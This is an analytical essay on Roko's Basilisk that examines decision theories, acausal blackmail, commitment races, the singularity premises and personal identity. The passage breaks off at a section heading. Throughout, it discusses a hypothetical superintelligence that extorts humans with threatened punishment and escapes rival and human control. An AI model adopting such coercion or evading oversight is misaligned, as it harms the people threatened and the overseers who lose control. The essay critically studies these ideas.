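The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the usual amounts in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicts the choice. She puts the million in the opaque box if she expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

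Players who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. A causal decision theorist still takes both, because the predictor has already made her choice and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever she put in the opaque box. With these sums, players who take only the opaque box do better on average as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival in philosophy, recommends whichever act would be the best news, so its followers take one box. But it gives odd advice in other cases. If smoking were harmless, but a lesion in the arteries caused both a love of smoking and lung cancer, an evidential decision theorist who would enjoy smoking would still refrain, because taking it up would be a sign of the lesion, even though refraining wouldn't prevent cancer. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both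 taking one box and smoking in this case.

His solution is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same person. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, since that adds $1,000 whatever the other copy does. Both copies reason this way, so each gets $1,000.

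Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the copies to two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, so will the other. A copy that understands this knows its reasoning will reach the same conclusion in both rooms, so it cooperates. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has something like a mental copy of the player, but the lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning.

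Logical decision theories use this kind of link. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent treats its choice as the result of a calculation that other minds may also be running or predicting. The cryptographer Wei Dai went further with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows whichever overall plan would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Yudkowsky and Soares added functional decision theory (FDT) to the family in 2017.

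A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how such an agent might give something up after it has already received all the benefit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves anyone she thinks is lying. A causal decision theorist would have nothing to gain by paying once in the city, knows this in advance, and so cannot honestly promise to pay. An FDT agent would pay, so it can make the promise honestly. If death counts as a loss of $1 million, travellers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who would not lose $990,000.

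Roko's AI would be like the traveller in the city. It would already exist, so punishing people would use resources and no longer gain it anything. But if people in 2010 could tell which possible AIs would punish them, and gave more as a result, an AI with a policy of punishing them would be more likely to exist.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's standard example doesn't involve a superintelligence. Alice knows the exact source code of Bob, an agent who will exist only after she has made her choice. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Because Alice can read this threat in his code and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob has never sent her a message.

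If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails. He would treat Alice's choice as already made and would not waste resources on punishing her, and Alice could see this in his code. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice has in effect been running a copy of him in her head. The copy made the same decision he makes now, so a decision to punish is also what frightened Alice into complying.

Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that the Basilisk threatens only people who accept theories of this kind. But in this example, Bob's theory matters more than Alice's. If Alice follows CDT and can see that Bob would punish her for refusing, she pays, because paying causes him to spare her.

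### Bluffing, refusing and humane values

Bob would do best if Alice believed his threat and he never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, comparing it to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by being trusted and then defecting. A blackmailer who can bluff avoids the effort of punishing those who refuse.

Suppose the AI gains G from each gift and loses c each time it punishes someone who refuses. A person gives with probability p if the AI really would punish, and with probability q if it is bluffing. Compared with bluffing, a real threat gains the AI (p − q)G per person on average and loses it (1 − p)c. If people cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, p equals q and the AI only loses by carrying out the threat.

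That reply is weaker if people can tell the difference even slightly, because punishing might cost a superintelligence very little. If a gift is worth $10,000, a punishment costs $1 and p is 10%, carrying out the threat is worthwhile once p exceeds q by more than 0.009 percentage points. Defenders of the reply say a superintelligence could examine what a person had thought about and become almost certain that the person was guessing. For a benevolent AI, c also includes the victim's suffering, so punishing would be worthwhile only if each gift saved lives on the scale Roko imagined.

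The next reply is that Alice can refuse. A blackmailer who knows that she never gives in has no reason to threaten her. Suppose she loses 1 if she gives in and 9 if the blackmailer carries out a threat, and he threatens only people he expects to give in. If his predictions are right 99% of the time, someone who always refuses loses 0.09 on average, and someone who always gives in loses 0.99. If he is right only 80% of the time, the average losses are 1.8 for always refusing and 0.8 for always giving in. With these numbers, refusing is better only if he is right more than 90% of the time.

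Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents resist extortion for this reason. The policy deters a blackmailer who responds to it, but not one who carries out threats regardless of what the victim would do. Defenders reply that giving in even to the second kind is a mistake in a world with many agents, since others would learn to pose as reckless blackmailers. That seems plausible, but it depends on what other agents exist and how well they can disguise themselves.

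Yudkowsky objected that an AI with humane values would not torture anyone. This objection applies to the AI in Roko's post if humanity's extrapolated wishes rule out torture. In 2010 he also suggested that a friendly AI should cancel the effects of anything people had done in response to real blackmail, so that no blackmailer could gain from it. Later versions of the Basilisk avoid the objection by replacing the benevolent AI with one that simply wants to exist, but they lose the benevolence that made Roko's version disturbing.

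### Threats and trades

In 2010, Yudkowsky advised accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring acausal blackmail, which requires being able to tell the two apart. Suppose a man enjoys playing the drums at night, and his neighbour pays him $50 to stop. That is a trade, because both prefer the deal to what would otherwise have happened. If he hates drumming and bought the drums only so that she would pay him to stop, it is a threat. She hears the same noise and the same offer in both cases, but if she had been unable to pay, he would have drummed only in the first.

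On this account, a threat is an agent's plan to harm someone in a way that leaves the agent worse off too, so it makes sense only as a way to change what the target does. Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent would have done with no prospect of influencing the target, and there seems to be no agreed formal way to work that out. This is especially difficult for agents designed with bargaining in mind, since they may have no behaviour that is independent of it.

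The Basilisk is one of the easier cases in which to tell a threat from a trade. An AI that cared about everyone would by default give good lives to donors and non-donors alike, so hurting non-donors or denying them that good life would clearly be a threat. An AI that cared only about paperclips would by default give people nothing, so rewarding those who had helped build it would be a trade.

### Who commits first

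The replies assume that people can adopt a policy of refusal and keep to it. A LessWrong contributor who was worried about the Basilisk pointed out that the forum's members agree that it fails but disagree about why. He also argued that someone who hears of the policy only after thinking through the threat may adopt it too late. People cannot reprogram themselves, so someone who resolves to ignore all blackmail may later be frightened into complying.

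This weakens the claim that anyone can simply decide to be immune, but it also makes people poor targets. A commenter on the forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that human laziness was enough to defeat the argument, because nobody changes what they give in response to acausal blackmail. Someone who forgets about the threat and carries on as before has refused it without any resolve. The AI gains nothing by punishing people who would never have given, and it spares those who do give. The threat could be useful only against people who might have given and whose choice depended on whether it was sincere.

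The original post in that discussion tried to avoid relying on blackmail. Perhaps only one person in 10,000 in an ordinary world ever wonders about the Basilisk, while nearly everyone does in a universe full of simulations made to test people. Finding yourself wondering about it would then favour the simulated universe by a factor of 10,000. But if that universe had an initial probability of one in a billion, its probability would rise only to about one in 100,000. The poster later conceded that the reasoning might be flawed, because philosophers disagree about how to treat this kind of evidence.

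The same poster noticed that simulations could give even a causal AI a reason to punish. If the AI suspected that it was in a simulation whose makers would hurt it for being lenient, punishing people would cause the makers to spare it. However, it would have just as much reason to fear makers who punish cruelty. Another commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, where a person who bets on one god may anger another.

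A more general difficulty is that two sides can both try to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) discusses agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel therefore wins, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

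*The Commitment Races problem* explains that committing "first" means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of the date. An AI built in 2060 could therefore commit "before" a person in 2010, if that person worked out the AI's policy before settling on their own. The person has an advantage too, because by 2060 the AI can look up what they did. A causal AI would treat that as settled and not carry out the threat. An updateless AI might still follow the plan that would have seemed best before it knew what the person did.

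The same post describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what bullying is. Suppose A and B must divide $100, and B can use at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about $67 for A and $33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and both are committed to fighting.

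Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem, but it has proved hard to dismiss. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

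Better ways of making commitments would not necessarily help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make a binding promise also makes threats more credible. Ransomware, for example, works better if the criminal can guarantee that paying will restore the victim's files.

### What philosophers say about FDT

Both the Basilisk and the policy of refusing blackmail depend on theories that most academic philosophers reject. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile blog post, says that no academic decision theorists accept FDT.

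The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face anything similar again. He thinks this person should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

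The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint with a more extreme case. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases expected the person to take the right box, so she put a bomb in the left one and wrote a note saying so. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. MacAskill holds that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the better result.

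*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is one of several replies. Defenders point out that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they nearly always save $100. On their view, the victim is like a gambler who loses a bet with excellent odds and then calls it foolish. This is a good defence of choosing that policy in advance, but MacAskill asks what to do when the bomb is visible.

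By his principle, Roko's AI should also not punish anyone if it knew that the donations were over and that punishing would gain it nothing. So critics of FDT who think one should pay the $1 blackmailer do not need a policy against the Basilisk if the AI agrees with them about decision theory, though it might not.

Schwarz gives another case, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children, even though he will be miserable. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* calls this unfair and offers a version in which the father followed whatever theory the son follows. Followers of CDT then never exist, so FDT does better. But this changes the problem, because in Schwarz's case the father followed FDT regardless of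 what his son did.

Schwarz also shows that refusing blackmail doesn't require a new decision theory. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in also refuses under CDT, and blackmailers who know this leave them alone. By the same reasoning, an AI that followed CDT and enjoyed revenge would punish people. But it would do so because of its values, and Roko's argument gives no reason to expect an AI to have those values.

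The most serious criticism for the Basilisk concerns how an FDT agent compares its options. The agent has to imagine that its decision procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. Since the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, and that nobody has a good model of how to reason from impossible ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this gap is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions. But those mathematicians do not yet know which claims are false, whereas an agent may know its own program well.

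MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines are running the same procedure. For example, one calculator might show 5 where another, made abroad, shows −5. Their answers match if the foreign makers use the minus sign to mean "positive", but nothing inside the machines settles whether they do. Alice and Bob avoid much of this problem because Alice has Bob's exact code. When a person has only a rough idea of an AI, FDT does not settle whether the AI's choice and the person's expectation are linked as the threat requires.

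Nobody has shown that any of these theories recommends the punishment. A proof would have to state what the AI stands to gain and lose, how people respond to sincere threats and to bluffs, and what each side's choice implies about the other's, none of which Roko supplied. The gap in FDT is also an obstacle to proving that its followers can never be blackmailed. In 2010, Yudkowsky called his advice to ignore acausal blackmail obvious, but said that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT. A LessWrong commenter has since suggested trying to write a self-interested program that reasons its way into giving in to such a threat, then checking each step for mistakes.

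## Which parts of the singularity the Basilisk needs

Roko treated the singularity as an event and the AI as its result. He wrote that "if a positive singularity does occur", the "resultant singleton" may have committed itself to punishing people. LessWrong interprets the singularity here as an intelligence explosion and the singleton as a superintelligent AI, but either could occur without the other.

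### From an event to a being

Some later accounts blur the distinction. IFLScience describes the singularity as a situation, writing that Roko imagines a "positive singularity" that "will exist" in the future. The Conversation treats it as a stage in the machine's development, in which AI "will reach" the singularity and become self-aware and finally all-powerful. The abstract of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* says that the AI itself is "sometimes known as the 'Singularity'". Singler studies expectations about this "being with agency" as a form of implicit religion.

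The change of meaning makes the argument look stronger than it is. If "the Singularity" is the name of the punisher, anyone who expects a singularity seems to expect a punisher. But a person can accept all of Good's or Chalmers's reasoning about an intelligence explosion and still expect many AIs, or one that obeys people. The Conversation also describes Roko as asking what to do if we are certain that such an AI is coming, but he did not claim to be certain. None of his premises requires self-awareness, because a program that felt nothing could still carry out a policy. Singler's comparison with religion fits these retellings better than it fits Roko's paragraph, in which people can still choose which AI to build.

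### What each premise takes from the singularity

The first five premises of Roko's argument concern what the AI is, what it wants and what it can do. They draw on the singularity to very different extents:

| Premise | Feature of the singularity that supports it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds a superintelligence | Superintelligence | Nothing |
| 2. Nobody can stop it | An explosion that puts one system far ahead | Rivals who fail to catch up or unite |
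| 3. It wants to have existed sooner | None directly | Goals that an earlier start would serve |
| 4. It can tell who knew and did not help | Superintelligence | Surviving records |
| 5. It can reach those people | Nearness if they are alive, superintelligence if they are dead | Physical access, or enough information to rebuild a person |

Premise 3 depends on the AI's goals. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 100 people die every minute, so a benevolent AI might value a gift that brought its arrival forward by one minute at about 100 lives. The speed of progress after its arrival hardly affects this figure, because even an AI that needed fifty years to end disease would finish a minute earlier if it started a minute earlier.

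Premise 4 is less demanding than it sounds, at least for people who left records. Forum posts carry usernames and dates, and charities and banks record donations, so a human investigator could identify many people who discussed existential risk but did not donate. A superintelligence would be better at finding people who read Roko's post without commenting publicly, but it would still need some trace, such as a server log or an email to a friend.

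### Many AIs of similar strength

Suppose AI improves slowly, and by 2060 a dozen companies and governments own superintelligent systems of similar ability. If one of them wanted to punish people who gave too little in 2010, the others could refuse to allow it, and a court could order inspections of its computers.

Even weak enforcement might be enough to make punishment not worthwhile for the AI. In the earlier example, each gift is worth $10,000 to the AI, punishing someone who refuses costs it $1, and 10% of people give when the threat is real. Carrying out the threat was worthwhile if its sincerity raised giving by more than 0.009 percentage points. If each punishment also carried a 1% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, its expected cost would rise to about $10,000. Sincerity would then have to raise giving by more than 90 percentage points, which is impossible when only 10%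 of people give.

However, the AI needs only enough power to punish people without being stopped. It does not have to be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which requires supremacy over every rival. Many governments have tortured people inside their own borders without ruling the world. An AI that punished simulated copies would need even less territory, since it could run them on a hidden computer. A law against this would work only if inspectors could find the computer.

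An intelligence explosion is the most direct route to premise 2, but a slow rise could also end in a singleton. The rivals might merge, or people might give one system more and more authority because it governed well.

### A singularity centuries away

If the singularity comes in 2300, a gift made in 2010 probably has much less influence on it. If spending on research grows by 2% a year, the world will spend about 380 times as much each year after three centuries. Early work might still matter if it set the direction of later work, but the donor's responsibility becomes hard to trace. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports a related objection from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, that present-day people have only a very indirect role in the AI's existence if it develops by repeatedly improving a simpler "seed" program. Stross compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother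 for failing to foresee her descendant.

The targets would also be dead, since someone who read Roko's post at 25 would be 315 years old in 2300. A few might have arranged for a company to freeze their brains, which *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) discusses as a possible way to reach a future with advanced AI. If it worked, those people would be easier to reward or punish than the rest of the dead.

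For everyone else, the AI would have to work from records. Chalmers calls this "reconstructive uploading", and lists brain scans, medical data, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony as possible sources. He thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from them, because all human brains have a similar design and the records only have to supply what is particular to that person.

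RationalWiki replies that accurate copying would take a vast amount of data, most of which no longer exists and couldn't be recovered without reversing entropy. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons, so recording the strength of each at five bits would take about 5 × 10^14 bits. A million words of a person's writing compress to about 10 million bits, or one fifty-millionth of that amount.

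The comparison exaggerates the problem, since much of a brain's wiring may make no difference to who someone is. Identifying a person takes very little information, since 37 bits are enough to pick out any one of the about 100 billion people who have ever lived. So the AI could easily know who failed to donate while knowing far too little to rebuild them.

Private memories are the hardest part of a person to reconstruct. Suppose the records leave open 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts about a woman's memories, such as whether she once lied to her sister about a broken window. About 10^301 different people would fit the evidence, far too many for the AI to build. Physicists generally think the exact state of the universe preserves traces of everything that has happened, but many of those traces are in heat and in light that left the Earth long ago, and no machine can catch up with the light.

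A superintelligence might therefore build someone who would convince the dead woman's friends, but it could not know whether it had got her unrecorded memories right. The Last Word on Nothing describes the AI as creating "a perfect virtual simulation" from people's data, but the data would not be enough to make the simulation perfect. It also mentions versions in which the AI invents time travel and abducts the original person. Those versions avoid the problem of missing data, but no singularity claim implies that an AI could travel through time.

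### Whose suffering it would be

Punishing even a perfect copy would be pointless if the copy felt nothing. According to biological theories of consciousness, only living things can have experiences, so a simulated person would feel no pain even if it screamed. Chalmers thinks experience is more likely to depend on how a system is organised than on what it is made of. He argues that if surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it would be very strange for the patient's experience to fade while the patient noticed nothing and behaved as before. If he is right, a good enough simulation could suffer.

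A simulated copy could suffer without being the person who died. The best-known argument that this doesn't matter comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons divide a brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be the original person. But the original person seems to have the same reason to care about each of them as about an ordinary future self. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. He called this continuity relation R.

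On Parfit's view, someone who expects an AI to torture a good copy of them has much the same reason for fear as someone who expects to be tortured in old age. They have less reason to fear the torture of a poor copy, because its psychological connections to them are weaker. A simulation with an invented childhood, for example, would lack many of those connections.

The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a different lesson in 1970. In his example, someone plans to torture you tomorrow but promises to first replace your memories with another person's. Most people would still be terrified, which suggests that they care what happens to their body even if it no longer has their memories. A simulation in 2300 would not have any part of the victim's body.

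Chalmers adds a case in which a computer copies a man called Dave without harming him. Dave goes home to his friends and possessions, and it seems natural to regard the copy as somebody else. If the copy isn't Dave while Dave is alive, it is hard to see how his death could turn it into him. On the other hand, if surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months, he seems to survive. Speeding up the replacement until it is instant suggests that he would survive instant copying too. Chalmers leans towards this optimistic conclusion, but is unsure of it. The argument gives least support to survival through a copy built from records centuries later, because no chain of intermediate stages links that copy to the living person.

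Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. Fewer of them would probably think the person survives if the duplicate were built from incomplete records.

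The Basilisk's threat could still matter to people who do not regard a copy as themselves, because people also care about others. RationalWiki therefore goes too far in concluding that the Basilisk is meaningless to them. RationalWiki itself quotes Mitchell Porter's example of Egbert, an AI that will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. This threat can work if Tom cares about the puppies. Egbert would still have to know what Tom did, as premise 4 requires, but would not have to punish Tom or a copy of him.

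There is also a selfish reason that does not depend on Parfit. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is safe on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. He receives a truthful message saying that philosophers have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But the duplicate is reading the same message and is just as sure of being Dr. Evil, so neither can tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider the two possibilities equally likely and surrender.

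Elga supports the even split with a thought experiment. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and they duplicate him whatever the result. One of the two men wakes up and learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga thinks his confidence in heads should still be 10%, which is possible only if he had considered it equally likely that he was Al or the duplicate. If he had been 90% sure of being Al, the same information would raise his confidence in heads to 50%.

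Someone who thinks Al should be 90% sure of who he is can accept the 50%. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk. A gambler who knows a coin is fair faces a risk with known odds, but a person who has no idea which of two people he is may have no grounds for any particular odds.

Even if Elga is right, a reader of Roko's post has less reason than Dr. Evil to think they might be a copy. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, while the reader doesn't know that any AI will ever make copies. Elga's principle also applies only to people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable, so the copies would have to relive 2010 exactly as the reader experienced it. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* suggests that this world may already be such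 a simulation, but Elga's argument doesn't make that likely. He explicitly rejects the idea that people should think they are as likely to be brains in vats as ordinary people.

Copying the dead is also a problem for premise 3. RationalWiki points out that an AI able to recreate people could recreate those it was "too late to save". If a copy counts as the original person, the 150,000 people who die each day lose some time rather than everything, and a benevolent AI has less reason to regret a delay. If a copy is a different person, the AI has full reason to regret the delay, but it can punish only the copies and not the people who died.

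The conflict is only partial, because some people leave too few records for the AI to rebuild them, and nobody could rebuild anyone if humanity died out first. So a distant AI would still have a reason to pursue the aim Roko described, which was to make its own existence more likely. But the version with living targets is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on these arguments about copies.

### Superintelligence under human control

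Suppose the superintelligence does whatever a government tells it to. It could still find the people who gave too little and reach those still alive. But officials would decide whether to punish anyone, so the superintelligence's own wishes and decision theory would no longer matter.

People have motives for punishment that Roko's AI lacks. Edge observes that dictatorships are seldom kind to those who tried to prevent them from existing. A dictator who punishes old opponents frightens potential new ones. This is ordinary deterrence and needs no influence on the past. Governments have also treated doing nothing as an offence. In October 1793, during the Terror, the Paris Commune's list of political suspects included people who had done nothing against liberty but also nothing for it.

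A dictator with a superintelligence would be dangerous for these ordinary reasons, but this is not Roko's argument. The regime's likely victims are its opponents, who would have little reason to think that donating to AI safety would protect them. In Edge's version, the threat even extends to people who urge caution about AI, whereas in Roko's it was meant to make them give more to reducing existential risk.

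Human control over the AI before it starts running would also matter. Roko's remedy was to give the AI a different goal, and Yudkowsky, as quoted by RationalWiki, wrote that if he expected a design to torture people he would "just build a different AI instead". Both responses assume that the builders can foresee what a design will do and choose another. If they can, the punishment happens only if they permit it. Otherwise, it might happen by mistake, but Roko's argument gives no reason to expect that particular mistake.

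### What the threat can do without

The Basilisk does not need rapid progress. An AI could improve slowly from human level to superintelligence over fifty years while people handed it control of the courts, the power stations and the army. By the end it could meet all five premises, although progress never accelerated. Speed makes the threat more plausible only because an intelligence explosion could put one system ahead of its rivals within the lifetimes of today's readers. Growth that becomes infinite on a finite date is even less relevant.

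A permanent loss of human control would make the threat worse, but the threat doesn't depend on it. If people could remove the AI from power after ten years, they could cancel the rest of a punishment, but ten years of it would still be something to fear. They might also be too late to help a simulated victim, since a simulation running a million times faster than real time would get through a century of punishment in about 53 minutes. The AI does need to be safe from interference for that long, so the threat requires at least a temporary loss of human control.

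The threat is also stronger if the singularity is near, though this isn't strictly necessary. If the singularity comes after everyone now alive has died, the argument requires copies of the dead and a reason for the living to fear for those copies, and its claim that today's donations matter becomes much weaker.

Roko's argument requires a superintelligence, even though a human government could punish living people in much the same way. The AI must also be free enough from rivals and human control to carry out the punishment, as a singleton would be. The unpredictability claim supports none of the five premises, and it casts doubt on premise 6, that people living now can foresee the AI's policy.

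## Whether the Basilisk survives if prediction fails

Premise 6 of Roko's argument is that people living now can foresee the AI's policy. Roko needed this premise because his AI cannot send anyone a message. People in 2010 would have had to work out for themselves what the AI wanted, what it would do if they refused, and whom it would spare. If nobody can know such things about a superintelligence, the threat may still frighten people, but it gives them no reason to do one thing rather than another.

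### How much the victim has to know

Yudkowsky made this point in 2014. Under his own decision theory, two agents who cannot communicate can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if each knows a good deal about how the other decides, which is difficult even when both want to cooperate. LessWrong quotes his conclusion that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed by a future AI, even if they tried to be. Since an AI would rather bluff than spend resources on punishment, the victim has to know its reasoning well enough to rule out a bluff. Alice could do that because she had Bob's exact program, but Roko's readers had only a paragraph about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

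A defender of the Basilisk can reply that most of a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with the threat. Bank customers know they will be charged for an overdraft without knowing anything about the bank's software. Perhaps people similarly need to understand only the AI's short argument for punishing them, which Roko's readers could follow. But customers know about the charge because the bank publishes it and has charged people before, and nobody has seen a superintelligence punish anyone. The argument for punishment might also be one of millions that the AI considers and rejects. To know that the AI would act on it, a person would need to know a lot about the rest of the AI's mind.

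Yudkowsky wrote that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case somebody found a way around them. Readers therefore can't evaluate those obstacles. The argument he did give is a judgement about what people knew in 2014, and it doesn't prove that they could never learn more.

### When complying would pay

Suppose people can estimate at least rough probabilities. Let p be the chance that a future AI punishes people who did not help it, and q the chance that one punishes people who did. H is the harm of the punishment and C is the cost of helping. One person's donation hardly changes which AI comes to exist, so p and q stay about the same whatever that person does.

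Someone who does not help has an expected loss of pH. Someone who helps loses C for certain and has a further expected loss of qH. Helping is better only if pH is greater than C + qH, which means

(p − q)·H > C

Suppose p is one in 500, or 0.2%, which is Roko's figure. Suppose also that helping costs $10,000 and that the person would consider the punishment as bad as losing $10 million.

| q | (p − q)·H | Average result of helping, after its cost |
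|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | Gain of $10,000 |
| 0.05% | $15,000 | Gain of $5,000 |
| 0.15% | $5,000 | Loss of $5,000 |
| 0.2% | $0 | Loss of $10,000 |
| 0.3% | −$10,000 | Loss of $20,000 |

Popular versions of the argument leave out q, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. Once q exceeds 0.1%, helping is the worse choice, even though refusing is exactly as dangerous as before.

In Sci Phi Journal's short story *Roko’s Wager* (2022), engineers who take the Basilisk seriously help to create the AI, and it punishes them because it resents existing. A story can show only that such an AI is conceivable, but there are more realistic cases. Suppose a donor in 2010 gives $10,000 to the Singularity Institute to make AI safer, and the superintelligence of 2060 comes from a company that safety researchers had delayed for years. If this AI wishes it had existed sooner and punishes people who contributed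 to the delay, it will punish the donor and spare someone who spent the money on a boat instead.

### Ignorance and even odds

If people know nothing about a superintelligence's policies, they have no reason to think that p is larger than q, but that does not show that p and q are equal. Similarly, someone betting on the colour of a ball from a bag whose contents they don't know has no reason to prefer black to white, but they would be wrong to conclude that the bag holds the same number of each.

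The distinction matters most when the punishment is very bad. If H is equivalent to $10 trillion, helping is worthwhile once p exceeds q by more than one in a billion. The two chances have different causes, so they are very unlikely to agree to nine decimal places. Critics therefore can't know that the possibilities cancel out exactly, but they only need to say that nobody knows which chance is larger.

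The right choice for someone in that position depends on how they deal with ignorance. If they treat the two directions as equally likely, helping doesn't change the expected harm, so they should keep their money. If they follow Weatherson in separating uncertainty from risk, they may say only that p and q each lie between 0 and 1%. The worst case is then an expected loss of 1% of H for someone who refuses to help, and the same loss plus C for someone who helps, so even extreme caution favours keeping the money.

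A slight hunch is the awkward case, because a terrible enough punishment can turn almost any hunch into a reason to comply. Suppose someone is 51% confident that p exceeds q by 0.1 percentage points, and 49% confident that q exceeds p by the same amount. The expected difference is 0.002 percentage points. If H is $10 million, helping is worth $200, far less than it costs. If H is $10 billion, helping is worth $200,000.

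### Pascal's wager and the perverse god

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, used even larger stakes to argue for religious belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, he held that betting on God is rational even if God probably does not exist, because the possible benefits are so vast. If the reward is infinite, any chance of it above zero outweighs any finite loss. Many people have noticed that this argument resembles the Basilisk, which The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* calls "basically the deal offered by most religions".

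The classic reply to Pascal is that he left out the other gods. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* credits the eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot with an early version. The closest parallel to q is Michael Martin's "perverse master." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cites it as an example of a god who might punish people for wagering on him and reward those who don't.

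Some defenders of Pascal answer that people should still bet on some god and hope it is the right one. A reply in the notes is that infinite rewards could also come from something that gives them regardless of what people believe, such as a "supreme pleasure machine". Every choice would then have an infinite expected value, so the wager would give no reason to prefer any of them. Philosophers still disagree about how much the objection proves. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan argues that its most common and ambitious version fails, and defends a more modest one.

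The Basilisk avoids part of this dispute because its stakes are finite. An AI that treats everyone equally well drops out of the inequality, so only AIs that treat helpers and non-helpers differently matter. The Basilisk also involves a kind of machine that companies are trying to build, so p does not depend on anything supernatural. But it is weaker than Pascal's wager in one respect, because someone who worries about the Basilisk can only guess what a machine decades away will count as help, whereas a Christian who accepts the wager can consult scripture and a church about what God wants.

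Even with scripture, Pascal's wager can be reversed. Smilansky (2022), in *Reversing Pascal*, argues that a God who cares deeply about moral conduct would punish religious wrongdoers more than secular ones, so a secular life is the safer bet. Roko's AI follows a similar rule, sparing people who never heard of existential risk and punishing those who knew about it but did too little. *Religion, Hypocrisy and Betting on Secularity* (2023), a reply to Smilansky, shows that his reversal depends on several empirical, ethical and theological premises. Likewise, anyone who claims that q is larger than p needs premises about AI as hard to support as Roko's.

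### Pascal's mugging

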